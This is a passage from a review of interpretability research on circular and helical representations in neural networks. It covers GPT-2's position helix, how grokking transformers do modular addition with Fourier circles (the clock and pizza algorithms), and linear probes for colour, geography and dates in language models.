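| Galactica, 6.7 billion parameters | Closer to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot, 110 million parameters | Waves, but in a different pattern from GPT-2 small |
| GPT-2 small's design, trained on neuroscience articles | A weak decline over 450 tokens, a dip below zero, then a return to zero |

GPT-2 XL has the waves even though it lacks a clean helix, possibly because its waves are spread over more than three dimensions. The last row is the most informative one. The design is that of GPT-2 small, so the architecture alone does not produce a helix. (One reader of Yedidia's work also plotted Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M and found nothing similar. But these models encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism and have no table of learned position vectors, so that comparison means little.)

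### Why a helix?

Several explanations for the helix have been proposed, but none is established. Yedidia's readers suggested that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens. Moving three tokens back on a helix takes the same turn and the same shift along the axis from every starting point, so one set of weights can handle all positions. A straight line also has this advantage, because moving three tokens back along it takes the same shift from every point.

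A second suggestion does distinguish the two shapes. Before each layer, a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size. On a long straight line, the vectors for distant positions would all point in nearly the same direction and become hard to tell apart after rescaling. A plain circle avoids this but returns to the same point after each turn, whereas a helix fits a long curve into a small space without repeating. This explanation is the most plausible, but if it is right, we would expect a helix in most models with learned position vectors, and most of the OPT models don't have GPT-2's regular waves.

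The waves in GPT-2's position vectors could also be a side effect of compression. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. The averaged activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in its first three principal components, and six components hold 95 per cent of the variance. In their toy example, many points lie around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. When the points are compressed into five dimensions, the similarities can no longer fall to zero and stay there, so they dip below zero and rebound. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and use it to explain the twists in the character-count curve.

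Luo and Love also reject the idea that the waves reflect the structure of sentences and paragraphs, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. Yedidia wondered whether circular patterns are simply easy for transformers to learn. He mentioned a network that does modular addition with sines and cosines, but said this might be a coincidence.

### Whether GPT-2 needs exact positions

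In a follow-up, Yedidia tested what GPT-2 small does with the helix. He studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. Some heads attend mainly to the previous token. The obvious way to do this would be to find the current token's position on the helix and go back one step.

To test this, he averaged the position vectors in groups of ten, so that the ten neighbouring tokens in each group had the same vector. The output hardly changed, and the main previous-token heads still attended to the correct token. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100.

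The missing precision came from the rule that tokens can attend only backwards. Each token has one more token before it than the last, so early heads that attend evenly to everything before them can derive positions from that. Yedidia measured the result by feeding in one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average activation, which left only the information about position. At layer 2 this information also formed a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but along a different path. When he averaged these later vectors in groups of ten, the early previous-token heads failed badly. A more precise head in layer 4 was barely affected, because it mostly collects the results of the earlier heads.

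The early heads do not step back along the helix at all. On Yedidia's reading, a head compares the tokens with the direction in which the helix is running at the current position, so that later tokens score higher. The ban on looking ahead removes every token after the current one. The head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, which leaves the previous token on top. (It therefore stumbles when the same token occurs twice in a row.)

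That mechanism needs a direction that points towards later positions, which a straight line would provide just as well. The averaging experiments don't test whether the model depends on the helix's turns either, since averaging ten neighbours on a helix gives a coarser helix. They show that GPT-2 uses fine-grained information about position and that this information lies along a helix. A sharper test would move a token by exactly one turn, changing only its place along the axis, and check whether the model confused the two positions.

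Token positions are the closest of the three cases to the calendar circles, because training on text shaped their vectors. But the model receives each token's position as part of its input, so it doesn't need to infer from the text that position 12 comes after position 11, as it does to learn that April comes after March.

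## Modular addition, 2022 to 2023: circles and the algorithm that uses them

In 2022 and 2023, researchers found circles in networks that learned modular addition from equations between arbitrary symbols. Their inputs contained nothing like the sine and cosine of the starting direction that the heading-tracking network received, or the token positions that GPT-2 receives. One group of researchers traced step by step how a network used its circles to do the addition.

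### Grokking and the first circles

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the equations were a network's only evidence that 12 comes after 11. In the most dramatic run, a network trained on half of the division equations got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to master it. Power and colleagues called this late success "grokking".

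To see what the successful networks had learned, they plotted the output layer's weights, which contain one vector for each possible answer, using t-SNE, a method that places vectors on a plane and keeps close neighbours close. In the plot for modular addition, they could trace a line through the points by repeatedly adding 8. They wrote that embeddings for modular arithmetic tend to form "circles or cylinders", and found the structure more apparent in networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

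A circle can produce the step of 8. If each number is 12/97 of a turn from the previous one, rather than 1/97, adding 8 covers 96/97 of a turn and ends one place short of where it began, so numbers that differ by 8 sit side by side. Power and colleagues did not offer this explanation, and the plot alone is weak evidence for a circle because t-SNE preserves neighbours better than overall shape.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, with a 256-dimensional embedding for each input. Early in training, when the transformer could solve only its training sums, neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure in the embeddings. When it reached perfect accuracy on new sums, the embeddings formed a circle in their first two principal components.

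They explained the link with a simpler model, which adds two embeddings and passes the total to a second network, the decoder, which outputs the answer. In ordinary addition, if the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also answer 5 + 9 correctly, without having seen it. When the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, all pairs of numbers with the same sum share a total in this way.

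When embeddings lie on a circle, pairs of numbers with the same modular sum can have different vector sums. For example, if the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6, 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 both equal 2 modulo 7. But the vectors for 5 and 4 add up to a point on one side of the centre, while two copies of the vector for 1 add up to a point on the opposite side, along the same line through the centre. Liu and colleagues noted that a decoder could treat all the points in a "pizza slice" as nearly equivalent, which anticipated an algorithm described a year later.

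They also acknowledged that no dimensionality reduction method is guaranteed to find structure that exists, which makes it hard to show that networks generalise only when they have such structure. A circle that appears at the same time as the right answers might also be a by-product, and ruling that out required finding how the network calculated its answers.

### The network with modulus 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified the algorithm. Their main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It read two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and had to give their sum modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 passes through the data, with a weight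 decay of 1. The network soon solved every training sum, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The embeddings form a table with 113 rows, one for each number, and 128 columns. A Fourier transform rewrites each column as a constant plus 56 waves, each a mixture of a sine and a cosine. The wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles as the input runs through all 113 numbers. In a table of random numbers, all 56 frequencies would be about equally strong, but in the trained table only six had noticeable strength. The later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

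Each key frequency $k$ places the numbers on a separate circle, with $a$ at $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. A circle of frequency 1 would have the numbers in counting order. On the circle of frequency 14, neighbours differ by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than the modulus.

### Adding with angles

The calculation takes three steps. First, the embeddings supply $\cos w_k a$, $\sin w_k a$, $\cos w_k b$ and $\sin w_k b$ for each key frequency. Second, the attention heads and neurons combine these values by the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry. Write $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, so that $\alpha+\beta$ is the angle of the sum:

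$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

These are also the entries that result from multiplying two rotation matrices, so the step amounts to turning by $a$ and then by $b$.

Third, the network scores every possible answer $c$. The output weights contain $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$, and the same kind of identity gives

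$$\cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c+\sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c=\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For a prime modulus, this happens only when $c$ equals $a+b$ up to a multiple of the modulus. The right answer therefore scores highest at every frequency. The network adds the scores from the five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

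For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These add to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the angle of 2. In coordinates, 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 ≈ 0.97 (the terms are rounded). These are the coordinates of 2. The seven possible answers then score as follows.

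| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Both added | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62, a margin of 0.38. Frequency 3 arranges the numbers in a different order, which puts 1 and 3 almost opposite the right answer on the circle. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.40, so the margin grows to 1.60. Adding frequency 2 as well would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

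A large modulus makes extra frequencies much more important. With modulus 113, neighbours on the circle are 3.2 degrees apart, so with any single frequency the correct answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the best wrong one. If the five key frequencies had equal weight, the best wrong answer would score about 2.6 out of 5, a margin of about 2.4.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

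Periodic embeddings alone would not establish this algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues also checked the later steps. They began with the matrix that turns the activity of 512 neurons into scores for the 113 answers. If the network uses this algorithm, the matrix needs only ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. A matrix built from those ten patterns differed from the real one by less than 0.55 per cent of its size.

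Each pattern defines one weighted sum of the neurons' activity, and the algorithm predicts a function for each of the ten sums. For example, one sum for frequency 14 should follow $\cos w_{14}(a+b)$ and the other $\sin w_{14}(a+b)$ over all pairs of inputs. The predicted functions explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance in each sum. At the output, the formula $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, with one fitted weight per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores for all 113 answers across all 12,769 input pairs.

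Most individual neurons were also tied to one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines of a single key frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The output weights of the 44 neurons of frequency 14 consisted almost entirely of waves of that frequency.

They then tested the account by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation and measuring how much worse the network performs. They used the loss as the measure, which rises as the network gives the right answer less probability. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

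| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Neurons' activity reduced to the ten predicted directions | 0.00000012 |
| Scores reduced to the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| The ten predicted directions removed, everything else kept | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss significantly, and removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the middle of the table suggest that what lies outside the algorithm is mostly noise, but they are tiny changes to a tiny loss. The last row matters much more because it shows that the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions.

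There is evidence of all three grades for this network. The periodic structure is visible in the weights, the researchers could read the angle of the sum from the neurons, and the network fails without the circular components. The researchers also traced the products of sines and cosines from the embeddings to the answer, which shows that the network adds by rotation.

### When the circles form

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it existed at each point in training. They recorded the loss after keeping only the key frequencies in the network's scores, and separately recorded the loss on the training sums after removing only those frequencies.

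For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums, and it solved them just as well without the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the circles gradually formed and the network came to depend more and more on those frequencies, although its answers to unseen sums hardly improved. Test accuracy rose suddenly in a third phase, up to about pass 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

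This timing seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, who saw a circle only when the network generalised. Both results can hold if PCA shows a circle only once it dominates the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights concentrated sharply on a few frequencies during the third phase, so other components could easily have obscured an earlier circle. Not finding a circle in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks one.

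In this account, weight decay pushes the network towards the circular solution, because a solution made of a few waves needs smaller weights than a memorised table. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). This requirement is not general, since Power and colleagues turned off weight decay for their division run and it still generalised eventually. With enough training data, the delay disappears, and performance on training and test sums improves together. Grokking therefore concerns when a network finds the circular solution, and the circles do not depend on the delay.

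### The clock and the pizza

Networks can use the same circle for a different calculation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. They compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which only added up information from the two inputs. Both networks had circular embeddings and solved the task perfectly, but only the one with ordinary attention used the clock.

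The clock has to multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$, which attention makes possible. The network with constant attention instead starts from the midpoint between the two embeddings. In the plane of one frequency $w$, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the answer is a matter of finding the right pair of opposite slices. Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm. Averaging has halved the angle, and the network has to double it again. It can do so with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every $t$, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The score for an answer $c$ is then about

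$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks as the inputs get farther apart on the circle, which weakens the result. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 equal 2. At frequency 1, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 and 4, which are neighbours, but only 0.22 for 3 and 6, which are nearly opposite. A clock would give the right answer the same score in both cases.

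Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. They reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared the network's scores with both formulas. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With a single circle, the network solved 32.8 per cent of sums, and its errors occurred at the distances between inputs that the pizza formula predicts. With the first three circles, it solved 91.4 per cent, because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another, while the clock network solved every sum with three circles.

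A second test compared how small changes to each of the two input embeddings affected a score. The pizza algorithm averages the embeddings first, so equal changes to either one have the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effects generally differ. The two effects were 99.4 per cent similar in the constant-attention network and 33.4 per cent similar in the other network.

The researchers then trained many networks with different mixes of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks tended to shift from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to make this switch. Some networks may combine the two, using a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

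Many of the trained networks had no clean circle. Zhong and colleagues classed 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers as having circular embeddings, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Their measure requires the first four principal components to be almost pure waves, so it excludes networks whose components mix several frequencies. Some of the excluded embeddings looked like Lissajous curves, which are combinations of waves. Others formed a line, and the researchers left the algorithms these networks use for later work. Clean circles are therefore common but not certain even in networks trained only on modular addition, and finding one doesn't identify the algorithm.

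### Other groups, other shapes

The order of numbers around a circle depends on the operation and need not be counting order. Power and colleagues had pointed out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is the same task as adding modulo $p-1$ with the symbols renamed. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1. If the numbers are placed around a circle in that order, multiplying by 3 moves each of them one place.

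*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members that meets a few conditions, including that every combination can be undone. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining means doing one rearrangement after another. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. Apart from the trivial representation, which assigns the number 1 to every member, the basic representations for addition modulo 113 are rotations in a plane, one for each frequency.

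In the proposed algorithm, a network stores the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in its embeddings, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For rotations, the trace equals $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found.

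The researchers examined in detail a network trained on rearrangements of five objects. Two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in its scores. One is a number, 1 or −1, that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and the other consists of 4 × 4 matrices. When the researchers removed from the neurons the component for the product of these matrices, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Neither representation puts the 120 rearrangements around a circle, so on this account networks use circles for tasks that repeat in a cycle.

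Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks on this task from different random starting points, and found that the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They concluded that networks share a family of solutions, but that which of these solutions a network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) analysed the same kind of network and disputed the account for rearrangements. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that paper found circuits based on cosets and refuted the claim that one algorithm fits all groups. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. The numbers modulo 6, for instance, split into the blocks {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The first grokking paper already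 contained a hint of this, since its t-SNE plot for rearrangements of five objects showed clusters that were cosets.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found both explanations incomplete and proposed one that combines them. It supported this explanation with proofs that a network with the described structure must reach a certain accuracy. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others did not fit the explanation. Such proofs are a stricter test than fitting formulas and removing components, and the paper showed that an explanation can pass those weaker tests and still leave out much of what a network does. The evidence for rotations in modular addition is more direct, because Nanda and colleagues had traced the sines and cosines through each stage.

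### What the variants share, and how a network gets its frequencies

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and simpler networks without attention all follow one scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number between 0 and 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but neurons can do something similar. A neuron of frequency 14 is active for numbers close together on that frequency's circle and inactive for the rest, which narrows the answer to a set of candidates. Neurons of other frequencies narrow it to different sets, and the right answer is the number in all the sets.

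When McCracken and colleagues renumbered the inputs to undo the effect of frequency, the neurons from all three kinds of network responded in much the same way. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies at least a 50% chance that four randomly chosen frequencies give a margin above 0.4. This is consistent with the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings instead use every available frequency.

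*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the common structure geometrically. Two numbers, each represented on its own circle, define a point on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and addition maps the torus onto a single circle. The paper hypothesizes that the different architectures all approximate this map but divide it into different intermediate steps. If so, the clock and the pizza are two ways of approximating the same map. The distinction still matters because they fail on different sums when a researcher removes some of the circles.

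None of this explains why one network uses frequency 14 and another doesn't. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question using a network with one layer of 512 neurons and no attention, trained on all sums modulo 23. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that begins with the largest size and the best match between its input and output waves grows exponentially faster than the others in that neuron. By the end, each neuron has a single frequency, and the neurons together cover all 11 frequencies.

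The match concerns the waves' phases, or how far each is shifted. He and colleagues found that a neuron's output wave has twice the phase of its input wave. The reason is easiest to see if neurons square their input, the case that He and colleagues use for most of their theory. A neuron with frequency $w$ and phase $\varphi$ then computes

$$\big(\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)\big)^2=2\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big[1+\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)\big].$$

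Squaring produces the cosine of the sum, which the network needs, but with the phase doubled. Multiplying by an output weight of $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$ gives a term in $\cos w(a+b-c)$, where the phase cancels, plus others that still depend on the phase. He and colleagues found that the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread almost evenly around a circle, so the unwanted terms average to nearly zero across the group while the useful ones add up.

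One flaw remains because of the factor $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$, which is related to the pizza algorithm's weak spot. Summed over all frequencies, it creates smaller peaks at the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$, which are 3 and 1 for 5 + 4 modulo 7. The relative scores are 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 1 and 3, and −1 for the remaining four. This is presumably why He and colleagues describe the output as a "flawed indicator" of the right answer, though the network still chooses it.

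The competition between frequencies supports an earlier hint from Liu and colleagues. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the directions of their trained network's circle, they found that some of the necessary structure was already there by chance. The competition also offers a reason why different random starting points lead to different frequencies, although the proofs cover much simpler networks than a transformer.

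### From modular addition to weekdays

By the middle of 2023, then, researchers knew that a network could develop circles for a repeating set of symbols and calculate with them. Counting forward through the week is addition modulo 7, so a circle of weekdays in a language model was a natural guess, and these results may well have encouraged people to look for one. (Engels and colleagues put weekday and month questions of this kind to language models in 2024.)

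But this was still a guess, because the networks in these experiments were trained only on arithmetic tables. They went through the same few thousand sums many thousands of times, usually with a penalty on large weights. In a language model's training data, weekdays appear mainly in ordinary sentences, where wrapping from Sunday to Monday rarely matters. A language model could also memorise the whole addition table for weekdays, which has just 49 entries. Nanda and colleagues warned that their measures were specific to small networks on one task, and Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their results applied to larger models doing practical work.

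Modular addition also gives no reason to expect calendar order, because all three frequencies available for a week work equally well. Frequency 2 would arrange the days as Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, and a network could add on that circle without losing accuracy. Extrapolating strictly from these experiments, one would have predicted one or more circles of weekdays, with frequencies that depended on the random starting weights. A circle on which Tuesday follows Monday is a more specific finding, so something absent from these experiments must cause it.

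## Probing language models for place, date, colour and number, 2021 to 2023

Unlike a network trained on arithmetic tables, a language model learns from text written by people who experience the days of the week in order. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tested how much language models learn from text about the order of colours, places, dates and numbers. Using mostly linear probes, they found that the models learn a great deal. Hue and longitude are circular, but the studies that covered them did not check whether the models represented them as closed loops.

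### Colour words

Hues form a circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement that matches human colour perception. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words, and ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words.

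The human data came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. Its three axes run from dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow. The researchers kept the 18 most common colour words and placed each at the average position of the chips people gave that name. To represent each word in the models, they averaged its activations over many sentences, either random ones from the web or simple ones built from a few templates.

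They then measured the similarity of each pair of words in the model and in CIELAB, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of values. BERT's best layer scored 0.26 with random sentences and 0.24 with the templates. A correlation of 0.26 means that the model and CIELAB give the same order for about 63 per cent of comparisons between pairs, where chance would give 50. The highest score was 0.33, for RoBERTa with the words given alone. But fastText, a relative of word2vec, reached 0.23, and plain tables of PMI values reached between 0.11 and 0.17. These models therefore do reflect the perceptual order of colours, but weakly, and much of that order is available from word counts.

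A second test gave higher scores. The researchers represented each chip by the average vector of the words people had used for it, and fitted a linear map from those vectors to CIELAB. After they subtracted the score for shuffled colours, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA explained 74 to 78 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 to 72 per cent for fastText and the PMI tables.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the linear map covers only 18 words. Even if the 18 vectors were equally far apart, with no colour order, a linear map could still send each word to its own colour, and chips with mixed names would land in between. Shuffling the colours doesn't reveal this, because it also breaks the link between chips and their names. The weak rank correlation is better evidence.

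Abdou and colleagues neither showed nor claimed to show a hue circle. Their 18 words included black, white, grey and brown, which do not belong on one. Much of the agreement between BERT and CIELAB came from broad groups. In both, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. The order of words within the groups, which a hue circle depends on, did not consistently match. A direct test would have kept only the vivid hues and checked whether their order returned from purple to red.

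### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected names of places, people, works and events, and ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They saved each layer's activation on the last token of the name. They also tested six smaller Pythia models.

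Their probes used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Stack the activations for $n$ names as the rows of a matrix $A$, and put the true coordinates or dates in the rows of $Y$. The probe is the matrix of weights

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, the second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The penalty matters because each activation in these models has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, enough for the probe to memorise the data it is fitted to. The researchers scored the probes on names left out of the fitting, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

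The table gives the scores for a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model. The last column is for a nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 neurons.

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
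| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. Within a model, the scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The Pythia models did much worse than the Llama-2 models. The researchers suspected this was because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on two trillion. Asking the model for a place's location before giving the name made little difference, so the location information appears at the name's tokens whether or not the prompt includes this request. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

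The nonlinear probes hardly improved on the linear ones, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly.

### Did the geography come from the probe?

A high score can mislead here, as it can for a circular probe on seven equidistant weekdays. Suppose a model had a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan", and these directions did not encode where the countries lie relative to each other. A probe could assign each direction the central coordinates of its country and add them up. It would then place every location at the centre of its country and score highly, even though the map came entirely from the labels.

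To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the fitting and then predicted the locations of places in it. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, and blocks of time. For each name, they measured the error as the share of names whose predictions fell closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so chance gives 0.5. The average errors for the 70B model were as follows.

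| Block left out | Error with the block included | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| American state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes' error more than doubled for unseen countries but stayed well below chance level. The probes tended to place these countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. The researchers called this weak evidence that the model has its own geography, which the probe must convert into degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of memberships could produce the same result, since a direction for "in Scandinavia", for instance, would move the prediction for an unseen Norway north. Predictions of dates held up much better for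 unseen centuries, but this is an easier test because most of those centuries fall between known ones.

The researchers then looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some that tracked location or date across every type of name. One neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its activation at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a work was written. The researchers also set a location neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles. The ten predictions that worsened most were all about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna.

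These interventions show that the model uses the neurons, but not that it uses a map. To test for a map, the researchers would have had to move a city's representation to a new position along the probe's directions and check whether the model's statements about distances or neighbouring cities changed to match.

### The same probes on GloVe and word2vec

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) objected that the text might contain the structure they found. He fitted the same kind of ridge probe to GloVe and word2vec vectors, which have 300 numbers per word and depend only on which words occur near each other. Louwerse and Zwaan had already derived crude city maps from newspaper text in 2009, without using any labelled cities.

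Barenholtz used 100 large cities and 194 historical figures, with a fifth of each set aside for testing.

| Target | GloVe $R^2$ | word2vec $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Longitude | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average temperature | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Birth year of historical figures | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Elevation | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| GDP per person | −2.58 | −0.97 |
| Population | −2.96 | −1.77 |

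The test set has only 20 cities, but the location scores do not depend on one favourable split. Over ten different splits, latitude averaged 0.74 and longitude 0.75. The failures at the bottom of the table show that a probe can't extract just any fact about a city. They are weaker evidence that the vectors lack those facts. A score of −2.58 means the squared error was more than three times that of guessing the average, which suggests the probe had too few examples. Barenholtz also accepts that the information could be present in a form his probes missed.

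Barenholtz also traced the source of the signal. Among common words, cities whose vectors were closer to "dengue" and "coconut" tended to be warmer, and those closer to "chemist" and "violinist" tended to be colder. When he removed the 20 dimensions that best captured country names, the GloVe score for latitude fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Removing random sets of 20 dimensions caused no comparable drop. This result is close to what had worried Gurnee and Tegmark, that a probe could assemble latitude from country memberships. Longitude depended much less on country names, and Barenholtz suggests that it comes from which cities people mention together.

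The comparison settles the narrow question. A linear probe can find latitude and longitude in vectors that contain nothing but word statistics, so finding them in Llama-2 doesn't show that the model has built anything beyond those statistics. (Karkada and colleagues later worked out why such coordinates are linearly decodable.)

Barenholtz's results with word vectors leave much of Llama-2's performance unexplained. The 70B model scored 0.835 on dates of death, whereas the word vectors missed dates of birth by about 350 years on average, which is accurate enough to separate ancient Greeks from Victorians but not Victorians from Shakespeare's contemporaries. Llama-2's score for places covered tens of thousands of names, many of them obscure, while Barenholtz chose 100 well-known cities. He attributes the gap to context, more training text and larger vectors, and says that it need not involve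 a different kind of representation. That is plausible, but the two studies used different names, so the size of the gap is uncertain. He also did not hold out whole countries, a test on which a model that represents where places are should do better than one that represents only which country each place belongs to.

### How a linear probe hides a circle

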